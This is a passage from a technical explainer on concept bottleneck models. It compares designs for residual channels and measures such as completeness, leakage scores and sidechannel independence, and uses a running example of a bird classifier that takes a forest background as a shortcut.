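A residual channel solves the problem by combining the two concepts. An auditor who sees accuracy jump when the channel is added might wrongly conclude that a concept is missing and search for it.

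Real tasks contain the same pattern. In MNIST-Addition, Debot and Marra's linear predictor judges each possible total separately. For a total of 3, it must accept the digit pairs (0, 3) and (3, 0) and reject (0, 0) and (3, 3), which is XOR again. The accurate models with a linear predictor depended wholly on the residual channel, and those that did not depend on it were very inaccurate. When Debot and Marra gave one of their models logical rules from decision trees trained on true concepts and labels, it became nearly perfect and relied very little on its residual channel.

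This difficulty arises when different combinations of concepts share a label, as they usually do when annotators label each image individually. The averaged versions of CUB and AwA2 avoid it because each class has only one concept profile. Training a linear and a nonlinear classifier on the true concepts helps show whether the problem is the concept set or the label predictor. If only the linear classifier does badly, the label predictor needs changing and the concept set can stay as it is.

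### High accuracy from meaningless concepts

Many recent models have no human annotations to run these checks on. They take their concept scores from a vision-language model such as CLIP, which turns images and phrases into vectors in a shared space. A concept's score is the similarity between the image's vector and the vector for a phrase such as "pointed ears", and a linear layer predicts the label from the scores. High accuracy does not necessarily show that the phrases cover the task.

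In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) tested this by replacing the phrases with random ones from a dictionary. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 64 random phrases gave 90% accuracy. They then compared random phrases with the same number of phrases chosen for each task by LaBo, a method that uses a language model. The last column is for a linear classifier that uses CLIP's image vectors directly, without concepts.

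| Dataset | Phrases | Random | Chosen for the task | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| CUB | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% |

This is mostly because each score measures the image's vector along one direction, whatever the phrase means. The vectors here have 512 dimensions, so scores along 512 independent directions would be enough to reconstruct them fully. The linear layer could then do anything it could have done with the original vectors. Wang and Paschke prove that if a linear classifier can separate the classes in the original vectors, a number of random concepts proportional to the dimension preserves that separation with high probability. In the table, far fewer concepts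 are often enough for most of the accuracy.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found an even starker case. Their linear models exceeded 85% on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, when the "concepts" were random strings of letters, and again when they were terms from Roman law. In this design the model learns a matrix W_c that turns image features f(x) into concept scores, and a second matrix W_f that turns the scores into labels. The prediction is

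W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x),

where W is the product of the two matrices. With enough concepts, W can be the same matrix that a plain linear classifier would learn, so it hardly matters what the concepts are. Tapli and colleagues' remedy is to put a nonlinear step inside the concept predictor, so that the two matrices no longer collapse into one and accuracy depends on the choice of concepts.

These results show a problem with applying completeness, I(Y;X|Ĉ) = 0, to predicted concepts. If the scores of 512 random phrases are enough to reconstruct the image's vector fully, the vector holds no information beyond the scores, and the random phrases are complete by this definition. Completeness measures how much information about the label the scores contain, not whether the concept names describe that information. Yeh and colleagues had noticed a related problem, that when an algorithm discovers concepts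 that make no sense to people but have a very high completeness score, the network may be relying on something hard to explain.

Accuracy becomes somewhat informative when it is compared with that of random concepts. Wang and Paschke report the relative gain in accuracy from replacing random phrases with chosen ones. For LaBo, the gain was 1.9% on CIFAR-10 and 24.7% on CUB, so the choice of phrases mattered for CUB's bird species but made almost no difference for CIFAR-10's ten easy classes.

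Tapli and colleagues propose a test that needs no training. They compute how strongly each image matches each phrase in the concept set, convert the matches into proportions that add up to 1, and take the entropy. The entropy is low when only a few phrases match an image strongly, and they treat this as a sign that the concept set is relevant. A second version first averages the matches over all the images in a class, because a concept can appear in an image without being relevant to the label.

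That can help weed out nonsense, but it doesn't test completeness. Deleting a phrase the task needs may leave the entropy low or even reduce it, since a shorter list has a lower maximum entropy.

### Completeness on other data

I(Y;X|C) is an average over a particular collection of images, so the same concepts can be more or less complete for a different collection. If only a tenth of the birds had black wings, instead of half, the rule for the species would be the same and the bill would still be missing from the concept set. But wing colour alone would determine the label for 90% of the birds, so I(Y;X|C) would fall from 0.5 bit to 0.1 bit and the completeness score would rise from 0.38 to 0.65.

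Adding new classes can make a complete concept set incomplete. CUB's 112 concepts give each of its 200 species a different profile, but a 201st species might share one of those profiles and differ only in its song or an unlabelled marking. A completeness check on the original 200 species cannot rule this out.

Another weakness of the estimated score is that it depends on a trained model. On photographs in which bill and background are unrelated, the model whose residual stores the forest assigns a probability of 5% to the correct label for half of the black-winged birds, and the estimated denominator falls to about −0.29 bit. The true denominator cannot be negative, so the model's probabilities no longer fit the data, and the score is not a usable estimate of completeness.

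Finally, a concept set may be complete only because it includes a spurious cue. Suppose a designer names wing colour and "forest background" but not the bill, and the forest accompanies hooked bills in every training photograph. These two concepts determine the label, so the completeness score is 1, a classifier given the true concept values is always right, and the designer could not detect the problem from these photographs. On photographs where bill and background are unrelated, the same concepts score 0.38 and the classifier's accuracy is 75%.

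## Choosing a form for the residual channel

When the concept set is incomplete, a designer can accept lower accuracy, name more concepts, or add a residual channel. The loss in accuracy varies a lot. In tests by Marcou and colleagues, the hard bottleneck model fell 17 percentage points short of an ordinary network on CUB-Incomplete and 24 points short on AwA2-Incomplete. But in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) classified skin lesions from only eight dermatological concepts with very little loss. Their model ranked a random malignant lesion above a random benign one 94.7% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the original network.

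Some of the lost accuracy may come from predicting each concept separately rather than from missing concepts. Most concept predictors work this way, so they can give high probabilities to two concepts that never occur together. Havasi and colleagues let each prediction depend on the concepts already predicted. On CUB with all 112 concepts, the share of photographs with every concept predicted correctly rose from 68.0% to 81.4%, and the hard model's accuracy on species rose from 79.5% to 81.7%. Their method is worth trying before adding features that nobody can interpret.

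Naming more concepts now takes less work because vision-language models can score phrases without human annotation. Yuksekgonul and colleagues replaced 170 labelled concepts for CIFAR-100 with 527 phrases from ConceptNet, a public knowledge graph, and accuracy rose from 52.0% to 60.0%, still below the original network's 70.1%. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) instead presents a method that extracts concepts from the image model's internal features and uses multimodal language models to describe them.

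If these steps leave too large a gap, the designer has to choose a residual channel. The forest shortcut from the bird example can occur in every design below, but in a different place in each.

### Extra neurons

The simplest design puts unlabelled neurons beside the named concepts:

ŷ = f(ĉ, r).

Researchers call this a hybrid CBM. The neurons in r can encode anything in the photograph that lowers the label loss. Correcting the wing colour replaces one number in ĉ but leaves r unchanged, including any number that encodes the forest.

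A spare neuron is meant to learn a missing concept so that the labelled neurons encode only their own. It did not do so reliably in a test by Mahinpei and colleagues, where the label was "yes" when at least two of three independent concepts were true. A model with only two labelled neurons already scored 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect, whereas a network given the true values of those two concepts scored 0.875. The labelled neurons' soft scores already carried the missing information, so learning it in the spare neuron would have barely reduced the label loss, which may explain the failure. Using hard concepts would have kept that information out of the labelled neurons.

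With many spare neurons, a model can predict labels without relying on the concepts. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) tested large hybrid models on CUB and CelebA. The models were accurate, but correcting their concepts had little effect on accuracy, and after several corrections even plain bottleneck models were more accurate.

### Weights that depend on the photograph

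Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, also add unlabelled neurons, but they compute the label predictor's weights afresh for each photograph:

ŷ = θ(x) · [ĉ, r].

Here θ is a network that takes the photograph as input and returns one weight for each concept, named or unlabelled. The model's output is the weighted sum of the concept values. For any single photograph, a user can list the concepts with their weights, which makes the model look as readable as a linear one.

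However, the weights can carry information too, and Debot and Marra count them as part of the side channel. Suppose r is empty, and θ gives wing colour a weight of +1 when the background is forest and −1 when it is water. The sum is then positive only for black-winged birds in forests, so the model computes C AND S without any unlabelled concepts. Correcting C doesn't change the weight, so the background still decides the answer for every black-winged bird. Sawada and Nakamura add a training penalty that keeps the weights steady under small changes, but going from forest to open water is a large change.

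A 2022 paper reported that the design cut the error on CUB from 19.9% to 17.7% with 144 unlabelled concepts, and to 18.3% with only 16. The comparison model had fixed weights, so some of that gain may have come from training θ rather than from the added concepts.

They also replaced named concepts with the same number of unlabelled ones. Accuracy hardly changed, but few individual neurons matched the removed concepts. The model had either learned other cues or spread the old concepts over several neurons. On driving images, the saliency map of one unlabelled concept covered a traffic sign, the signals and the cars ahead.

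### A separate score for each class

Yuksekgonul and colleagues start from a network that someone has already trained. They compute concept scores from its internal features h(x), train a label predictor on those scores, and freeze it. They then fit a second linear predictor that uses the features directly, and add the two results:

ŷ = f(ĉ) + w · h(x) + b.

The sum gives one score per class, so the residual channel contributes one number per class. They call this a hybrid post-hoc CBM.

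In the bird example, the frozen concept part gives black-winged birds even odds of belonging to the species and rules out all other birds. The residual only has to add ln(95/5) ≈ 2.9 to the log-odds for a forest and subtract the same amount for water. The model then reaches the same 97.5% accuracy on the training data as before.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2022) found that the residual raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 52.0% to 68.0%, close to the original network's 70.1%. It mostly changed predictions that the concept part had got wrong, they found, but they accept that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

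This design has two properties that the previous ones lack: deleting the residual restores the original model exactly, and correcting a concept changes the total score by the same amount with or without the residual, because the two parts are added. The second property is consistent with *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), where adding such a residual slightly improved accuracy and did not significantly change how much interventions helped. But the correction does not change w · h(x), so if that term is large enough, the answer stays the same.

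Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested what happens when a user tries to remove a shortcut. In one scenario, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, and no test photograph of a table did. They deleted the weight connecting "dog" to "table" and scaled up the remaining weights. Across ten such scenarios, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 75.0% without the residual, but only from 65.7% to 71.3% with it. They attribute the smaller gain to information about the dog that remained in the residual.

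This is direct, but not strong, evidence that a residual channel can preserve a shortcut after someone has removed it from the named concepts. The difference is small compared with the variation between scenarios. In a second experiment, 30 volunteers chose which concepts to delete without being told the cue, and the average gains were almost equal, at 9.9 points without the residual and 9.4 with it.

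### Two vectors per concept

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoid separate unlabelled neurons and give each named concept more room. For concept i, the network computes two vectors from the photograph, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and a probability p̂ that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

vᵢ = p̂ᵢ vᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) vᵢ⁻

for every concept. If the model gives "black wings" a probability of 0.1 and a person knows that the wings are black, the person sets p̂ to 1, and the label predictor receives v⁺ alone.

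Both vectors come from the photograph, though, and the correction only chooses between them. If both wing vectors contain information about the forest, that information remains after any correction. This is concept leakage, although Debot and Marra classify the vectors as a side channel, and the effect on the prediction is the same either way.

The gains reported in 2022 were up to 45% over plain bottleneck models on artificial data, and 5% over an ordinary network on CelebA. Corrections also worked much better than in hybrid models, partly because each p̂ had a 25% chance of being replaced with the true value during training, so the label predictor learned to respond to the correct vector.

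When the researchers deliberately set a few concepts to the wrong value, accuracy barely fell. They suggest that even the "wrong" vectors carry information about the label. This protects users from their own mistakes, but it also lets the model reach its answer using information that users cannot see or overwrite.

They also trained a model on 28 of CUB's concepts and used its vectors to predict the other 84. Accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 91.8% for a hybrid model, and they took this as a sign of interpretability. The result also shows that vectors named after 28 concepts contain a lot of information about other things. Because every bird of a species shares the same labels in this version of CUB, any cue that identifies the species, including the background, would help predict all 84.

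### Binary unknown concepts

Havasi and colleagues restrict both inputs to 0s and 1s. Their model draws hard concepts c and unknown concepts z at random, according to the probabilities it has predicted from the photograph, and averages the label predictor's output over many draws:

p(y|x) = average of p(y|c, z), with z ∈ {0,1}ᴸ.

Ordinary gradient training cannot adjust a random 0 or 1, so training uses a method called REINFORCE. It draws several versions of z and scores each by the probability the label predictor gives the true label when using it. The higher a version's score, the more likely REINFORCE makes it.

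Each draw can carry at most L bits. This limit is looser than it looks because the final average over 200 draws still varies smoothly with each bit's probability. Even a single bit is enough to store the forest.

Whether correcting a concept also changes z depends on how the user runs the model. If z comes from the photograph, the correction leaves it unchanged. If z instead comes from the amortization network, which predicts it from the concepts, z changes with the correction, and the background can affect the label only through errors in the predicted concepts. Havasi and colleagues trained that network so that the model could predict without its side channel, and the completeness score also uses it.

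In 2022 Havasi and colleagues trained hard concept bottleneck models on subsets of the concepts. Adding a side channel, z, for the unknown concepts raised the models' accuracy to that of soft, jointly trained models. When z was predicted from the known concepts, accuracy fell to that of a model with no side channel. Koh and colleagues had warned that a side channel could make interventions useless, but Havasi and colleagues tested for this and did not find it. On hospital records, correcting concepts worked as well as in a model trained on all the concepts. On CUB, it worked less well only when the model had one or two groups of concepts.

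### A selector for logic rules

The concept memory reasoner, which Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, introduced, has no unlabelled features in its final step. It learns a short list of logic rules, each of which requires, forbids or ignores each named concept. A neural network called the selector looks at the photograph and chooses a rule, and the model applies that rule to the concepts:

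p(y|x) = Σₛ p(s|x) · p(y|ĉ, rule s).

The residual channel here is the selector's choice of rule, which carries at most two bits if there are four rules. Even so, Debot and colleagues prove that the model can match the accuracy of any neural network on a yes/no task, whatever the concepts are. Their proof uses three rules: "always yes", "yes if every concept is present" and "yes if every concept is absent". The selector picks the first rule to answer "yes", and to answer "no" it picks the second if any concept is absent and the third if all are present. They point out that the selector then stands in for the label.

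To prevent this, they train the model to choose rules that resemble each example's concepts. But this training applies only to examples labelled "yes", and it doesn't stop the forest shortcut. Suppose the bird model has two rules, "yes if the wings are black" and "yes if the wings are not black". The selector picks the second for black-winged birds over water and the first for all other birds. The model then answers "yes" only for black-winged birds in forests (C AND S), and every bird of the species that stands in a forest still gets a sensible rule.

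A correction changes the concepts but not the selected rule. Unlike the other designs, this one has the advantage that anyone can read the list of rules before using the model, and software can prove statements such as "never answers 'apple' when the object is blue" for every possible input. An auditor of the bird model would have good reason to be suspicious of a rule that accepts birds without black wings, although the list would not mention the forest.

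### Turning residual directions into named concepts

A designer could also treat the residual channel as temporary. Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, use unlabelled features to find out what the concept set lacks and then try to name them. In their model, each named concept is the direction of a word in CLIP's shared space, and each residual feature is a direction that the model learns:

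ŷ = f_c(W h(x)) + f_r(U h(x)),

where the rows of W are the word directions and the rows of U are the learned ones. The procedure is as follows.

1. They train f_c to predict the label from the named concepts alone. In the same training run, with f_c held fixed at that step, they train f_r and U to supply what is missing.
2. They remove one learned direction and put a new one among the named concepts, starting from the average of the existing word directions plus some noise.
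3. They train the new direction to improve the prediction and, at the same time, to lie close to its five nearest words in a large list of nouns and adjectives.
4. They repeat this until no unnamed directions remain.

On CIFAR-100, a model with 372 initial concepts and 15 discovered ones reached 67.9% accuracy, compared with 54.5% for a post-hoc model with 1,175 concepts and no residual. On six datasets with human attribute labels, the procedure raised average accuracy from 58.1% to 70.1%. The gain on CUB was much smaller, from 59.9% to 62.4%, and Shang and colleagues suggest that the subtle differences between similar species are hard to capture in common words.

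If the direction is a spurious cue, the best outcome is that the procedure names it correctly and so exposes the shortcut. For example, a direction that detects forests would end up near "forest" or "tree", and a user who saw that word supporting a bird species could delete its weight.

Training the residual directions to match words in a list could also disguise a shortcut. Some cues, such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, may have no word in the list. The training would still pull the direction towards the nearest words, so the cue may get a name that belongs to something else. Good accuracy would not reveal the mistake, because the whole model is linear, and Tapli and colleagues got high accuracy from such models even with random strings of letters.

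A correct name can also mislead. Shang and colleagues present "nectar" as a successful discovery because it helped the model tell honeybees from dragonflies. They explain that honeybees often gather nectar from flowers. But if the feature responds to the flower rather than the insect, the model might classify a honeybee on a wall as a dragonfly. The experiments in the main paper don't test this, since none of them changes the backgrounds.

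### How much room to give the channel

The designs differ greatly in how much they can carry. The table compares five channels on a task with 200 bird species.

| Residual channel | What it can pass for one photograph | Enough to identify the species alone? |
|---|---|---|
| One binary feature | 2 values | No |
| One score per class | 200 real numbers | Yes |
| 20 binary features | about a million combinations | Yes |
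| 500 binary features | about 10¹⁵⁰ combinations | Yes |
| A 16-number vector for each of 28 concepts | 448 real numbers | Yes |

Even a small channel can carry a shortcut, since one bit is enough to encode the forest. The channel's size has more effect on whether the named concepts still affect predictions. Marcou and colleagues trained models with 20 and with 500 binary residual features on CUB-Incomplete. Correcting concepts improved accuracy with 20 features, but with 500 it made little difference however many concepts they corrected, unless they added a training loss that rewards correct answers after an intervention.

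This result probably occurs because a label code is easier to learn with 500 features, so training finds one sooner. The number of bits does not explain it, because 20 bits are already far more than the eight needed to give every species its own code. If ease of learning is the cause, designers cannot calculate a safe size in advance, and a practical approach is to add features a few at a time and stop when accuracy levels off.

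A channel of a few bits is also easier to inspect. An auditor can sort the photographs by the channel's value and look at each group. If a one-bit channel had learned the shortcut, the auditor would see one group of forests and one of open water.

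## Measuring how much of a prediction bypasses the concepts

A label predictor f combines the named concepts with the residual features, and the accuracy of the whole model does not show how much each contributes. An auditor can find out by changing either the concepts or the residual features and seeing how the predicted labels change, or by estimating how much information about the label each carries.

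### True concepts, random concepts, random residual

Zabounidis and colleagues recompute the labels after replacing part of f's input with the true concepts, the concepts predicted for another randomly chosen image, or a random residual. The table gives the results they expect from a model whose residual channel does not repeat the concepts.

| Change | Complete concept set | Incomplete but useful concept set |
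|---|---|---|
| True concepts | Same accuracy as a plain bottleneck model given true concepts | Higher accuracy than that bottleneck model |
| Random concepts | Falls to near chance | Falls, possibly to near chance |
| Random residual | Stays the same | Falls |

When the concept set is incomplete, the expected drop in accuracy from using random concepts depends on what the residual encodes. If a CIFAR-100 model's residual encodes "third class in its category", a random category will nearly always give the wrong class. If the residual encodes information that is useful on its own, accuracy should fall only by as much as the concepts had contributed.

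Here are their results for an unrestricted residual channel, next to a plain bottleneck model.

| Dataset | Model | No change | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, averaged labels | Plain | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| | With residual | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| OAI | Plain | 69% | 96% | 39% | – |
| | With residual | 72% | 78% | 67% | 46% |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 11% | 20% | 1% | – |
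| | With residual | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| CUB, original labels | Plain | 47% | 37% | 2% | – |
| | With residual | 76% | 77% | 74% | 2% |

On CUB, the model identifies birds almost entirely from unlabelled features, even though its concept set is complete. Random concepts lower its accuracy by only four points, while a random residual lowers it to 4%. An auditor who tried only the true concepts might miss this, because they raise accuracy from 79% to 93%. Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that a good result with true concepts is not enough to show that a model relies on them.

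True concepts can improve predictions a lot even though random ones, taken from another bird, do little harm. This is probably because the true concepts help the model choose between species that the residual already makes likely, whereas another bird's concepts mostly support species that the residual makes very unlikely.

With random concepts, the plain model scored 39%, while guessing uniformly among the four knee grades would score 25%. The plain model's score is a better baseline for "near chance" than one divided by the number of classes.

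Zabounidis and colleagues expect random concepts to make no difference when the actual concepts carry almost no information about the label, and they interpret the original CUB labels this way. That interpretation is doubtful because, by their own criterion, a plain bottleneck model should then do about as well as chance. The plain model identified 47% of the birds, and chance is 0.5%. The residual model seems to have made little use of concepts that could have helped it.

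They also tested whether statistical dependence between concepts and residual features predicts a model's accuracy when it is given the true concepts. On CIFAR-100, with 8 to 32 residual features, mutual information explained 79% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between models, while linear correlation explained at most 13%. But on CUB, correlation was the better predictor for five of the seven channel sizes. Both measures detect only whether the residual features repeat information already in the concepts, so in the bird example they are zero whether the residual features encode the bill or the forest.

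Random swaps give f combinations that never occurred in training, such as a gull's concepts with a hummingbird's residual. Some of the lost accuracy may come from that mismatch.

### Turning the channel off

Debot and Marra ask how often a prediction would change if the residual channel told f nothing about the image. They define two ways to run the same model. In default mode, the residual r comes from the image x:

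p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(r|x) · p(y|c, r),

where the sum runs over all values of c and r. In bottleneck mode, p(r) replaces p(r|x), so the image can affect the label only through the concepts. The sidechannel independence score (SIS) is the share of cases in which the two modes give the same label:

SIS = P(label in default mode = label in bottleneck mode).

A score of 100% means that turning off the channel never changes a prediction.

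The simplest choice for p(r) is the distribution of residuals over the training images. When the residual is a long vector of real numbers, using this distribution would mean running f once for every training image, so Debot and Marra use the average vector instead. That average may not resemble the residual of any real image.

In the bird example, the residual is 1 for half of the photographs, whether it stores the bill M or the forest S. In bottleneck mode, each model therefore gives a black-winged bird a 50% probability of belonging to the species. If ties count as "no", it predicts "no" for every bird. In default mode, each model predicts "yes" for a quarter of the birds, so its SIS is 75%.

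Two scores are comparable only if they use the same kind of replacement, because the choice can change the score a great deal. One version of the bird model selects between two logic rules, "yes if the wings are black" and "yes if the wings are not black". It selects the second rule only for black-winged birds over water, which are a quarter of the photographs. If bottleneck mode picks rules with these frequencies, it answers "yes" exactly when the wings are black. This differs from default mode for a quarter of the birds, so SIS is again 75%. But Debot and Marra's preferred bottleneck mode for this kind of model applies every rule and answers "yes" if any of them does. Here it always answers "yes", so SIS falls to 25%.

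SIS is an estimate from a finite test set of n cases. Debot and Marra bound its error with Hoeffding's inequality:

P(|estimated SIS − true SIS| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The paper gives an example in which an estimate of 60% from 1,000 cases has a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, which is too narrow. Setting the right-hand side of the inequality to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2000) ≈ 0.043, so the interval should be about 55.7% to 64.3%. For a margin of two points, the inequality guarantees only about 10% confidence with 1,000 cases, and an auditor would need about 4,600 cases to reach 95%. The guarantee also assumes that future images come from the same source as the test set.

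### Why SIS differs from the completeness score

The completeness score of Havasi and colleagues replaces the residual with an estimate made from the concepts, so the score can be 1 no matter how heavily f relies on the residual. SIS uses a replacement that depends on neither the image nor the concepts, so f loses whatever the residual was contributing.

Debot and Marra illustrate the difference with a deep concept reasoner, a model that generates a new logic rule for each image and applies it to the concepts. Suppose an image has five concepts, all true, and the correct label is "yes". The rule might require all five concepts, or only the first, or it might be "always yes", which ignores the concepts. All three rules give the right answer. If the concepts contain everything relevant to the task, the completeness score is high in each case, but nobody can tell why the network produced one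 rule rather than another.

The two scores can also disagree in the other direction. If a bird model's residual channel has learned nothing, turning it off changes no predictions, so SIS is 100%, even though wing colour supplies only 38% of the information about the species.

Debot and Marra considered predicting the residual from the concepts in bottleneck mode too. This would let a model with a linear label predictor learn more complicated rules, but it would put a neural network between the concepts and the label, so users could no longer read the weights as an explanation.

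### Extra information in the concept scores

Debot and Marra round their concepts to 0 or 1, which keeps concept leakage out of the comparison. With soft concepts, information can bypass the concepts' stated meanings even in bottleneck mode. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose two scores for this. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) of concept i is

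CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

where cᵢ is the true concept and ĉᵢ the model's score for it. It is positive when the score carries more information about the label than the concept itself does. The CTL of the model is the average over its concepts.

In the two-coin example, the penny provides 0.5 of the label's 1.5 bits. A penny score that also reveals the dime provides all 1.5 bits, so CTL is (1.5 − 0.5) / 1.5 ≈ 0.67.

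The interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

This leakage measure is positive when two concept scores share more information with each other than the true concepts do. Parisini and colleagues estimate these quantities from the distances between neighbouring data points. They conclude that one model leaks more than another only if both leakage measures are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about the same.

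They tested the scores on artificial data, where they could control how the label depended on the concepts. Both scores were close to zero for models with hard concepts, as they should be. An earlier measure, the oracle impurity score, was well above zero for the same models. The oracle score uses small networks trained to predict each concept from the score for every other concept.

Two models, trained on computer-generated pictures of coloured solids, predicted every concept and label correctly. When Parisini and colleagues replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model still predicted every label correctly, but the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. The measures CTL and ICL distinguished the two models without any intervention.

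Across six datasets, CTL's correlation with this kind of loss ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 and was higher than the impurity score's on all six. ICL's correlation was higher than the impurity score's on only three. Each correlation is based on only 12 or 14 model settings, and the weakest one for CTL falls just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold (p = 0.059).

A high CTL does not show what caused the leakage. Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons, and using a label predictor that was too simple for the task increased it in seven of nine. An auditor would need the checks on true concepts to tell these two causes apart.

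CTL can also miss leakage, because it subtracts one total from another. For example, a bird model's "black wings" score might actually encode whether the background is forest. If that score supplies 0.23 bit about the species and the true wing colour supplies 0.31 bit, CTL is zero. Concept accuracy of 50% would expose this extreme case, but a score that mixes some wing colour with some background could be harder to spot.

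The measure I(y; ĉ | c) avoids this problem because it counts only what the score adds to the true concept. In the same example it is 0.36 bit. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* gives a way to estimate it:

1. Train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the model's concept scores.
2. Adjust the confidence of both classifiers so that it matches how often they are right.
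3. On new examples, average −log of the probability that each classifier gives to the correct label.
4. Subtract the second average from the first.

The paper tests this on artificial data with 30 levels of leakage, varying the amount of noise and the number of examples, inputs and concepts. In nearly all settings, the estimate fell as the built-in leakage fell. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable classifier. Some estimates were negative, which the true quantity cannot be, and the paper attributes them to noise and limits of the estimator. The test checks whether the estimate moves in the right direction, not whether its size in bits is correct, so it gives more support for comparing similar models than for relying on any single figure.

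The same procedure works for a residual channel if the residual features r replace ĉ. It then measures the information available through the channel, but f may not use all of it.

Neither CTL nor ICL covers a separate residual channel, and Parisini and colleagues warn that a model can bypass its bottleneck through one. The scores are also unsuitable for models that represent each concept by a vector, because the estimator's error depends on the number of dimensions, which makes the subtraction meaningless. For those models, Parisini and colleagues measure how much information the vectors contain about the label and use the results only to compare models with one another. As they strengthened the training on concepts, the extra information disappeared from the concept probabilities, but the vectors contained more information about other concepts. The label predictor uses the vectors, so an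 auditor who measured only the probabilities would have wrongly concluded that the problem was gone.

### Accuracy that the concepts cannot explain

A cruder check needs no estimate of information. If a model predicts labels better than anyone could from the true concepts, it must be using something else. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define this surplus accuracy as

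Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0).

Kalampalikis and colleagues tested the measure on small pictures of clothing in ten classes, using eight broad categories, such as "tops", as concepts. A linear classifier given the true categories was right 60% of the time, but a jointly trained bottleneck model with soft concepts reached 91%, a surplus of 31 points. They then let each concept affect only the classes a designer had linked to it. Accuracy fell to 57% and the surplus to zero.

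A positive surplus is strong evidence of leakage if the classifier on true concepts is flexible enough. A surplus of zero is weak evidence against leakage, because errors in the predicted concepts lower the model's accuracy and can hide what it gains from leakage. When the concept set is complete, as in CUB with averaged labels, the measure cannot detect leakage, because the classifier on true concepts already reaches 100% accuracy.

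Kalampalikis and colleagues exempt models with a residual channel, since such models are meant to beat the concepts. For these they propose concept channel importance (CCI), which divides the credit for a model's predictions between the concepts and the channel. Let v be the reduction in the label loss when f receives only the listed inputs and averages over the others. The credit for the concepts is the average of what they add on their own and what they add to the residual:

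φ_c = ½ [v(c) + v(c, r) − v(r)].

The credit for the residual, φ_r, has the same form with c and r exchanged. CCI is the concepts' share of the total credit, φ_c / (φ_c + φ_r). Kalampalikis and colleagues look for models with a CCI above 0.5.

In the bird example, the bill and the wing colour contribute equally, so the model that uses the bill has a CCI of exactly 0.5. The forest is a slightly worse predictor than the bill, so it gets less credit, and the model that uses it has a CCI of 0.56. Strictly applied, the threshold would reject the model that uses the bill and accept the one that uses the forest as a shortcut.

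### A near-zero score for a model that ignores its concepts

With real photographs, it is hard to judge whether a measure is right because nobody knows exactly what a concept set lacks. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generate their own test images in *Measuring What Matters*. In one benchmark, a known rule assigns cartoon robots to two types according to body parts such as the head, mouth and feet. One deliberately faulty concept set lists the six foot shapes that appear in training instead of whether the feet are pointy, and 40% of the test robots have other foot shapes.

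They trained four kinds of model with this concept set. The table gives the leakage scores of Parisini and colleagues, measured in one training run, and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots selected for intervention. One column shows the change after rounding the model's concept predictions to yes or no, and the other shows the change after replacing them with the true values.

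| Model | CTL | ICL | Own rounded answers | True concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck model | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| Probabilistic model | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| Energy-based model | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 | +3.5 |

The energy-based model predicts the type of robot from its encoding of the image, not from its concepts. Its concept scores therefore contain almost no extra information about the label, which is why it does by far the best on CTL and ICL. It switches to predicting from the concept values only when a user corrects a concept.

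The column for rounded answers shows this. Rounding changes no yes/no answer, so any loss of accuracy must come from removing information the model was using beyond those answers. For the energy-based model, the test also works much like turning off a residual channel, because any intervention makes the model stop using the image directly. When Skirzyński and colleagues used concept labels from CLIP instead of from their generator, this model's accuracy fell by 44.5 points in the same test.

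The plain bottleneck model has the opposite result. Its CTL is about 30 times higher than the energy-based model's, but rounding its concept scores does not hurt its performance. The scores contain extra information that the label predictor apparently does not use.

Skirzyński and colleagues found the same gap between what a model stores and what it uses in the concept embedding model. Across four training runs, a simple classifier predicted from the concept vectors whether an unfamiliar foot was pointy with at least 99% accuracy. But the model's label predictor responded much less to pointiness in unfamiliar feet than in familiar ones. Detecting the forest in a residual channel with a probe therefore doesn't prove that the forest affects the label.

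Intervening with a model's own concept predictions takes little compute and requires no concept annotations. But it does not work for hard concepts beside a separate residual channel, because it leaves both the concepts and the residual unchanged.

### The measures on wings, bill and forest

The table shows the interventions, SIS and CCI for four versions of the bird model. In every version, f receives the wing colour as a hard, accurate concept. In the last version, the residual stores the answer, C AND M, and f does not use the wing colour. The random residual comes from another photograph.

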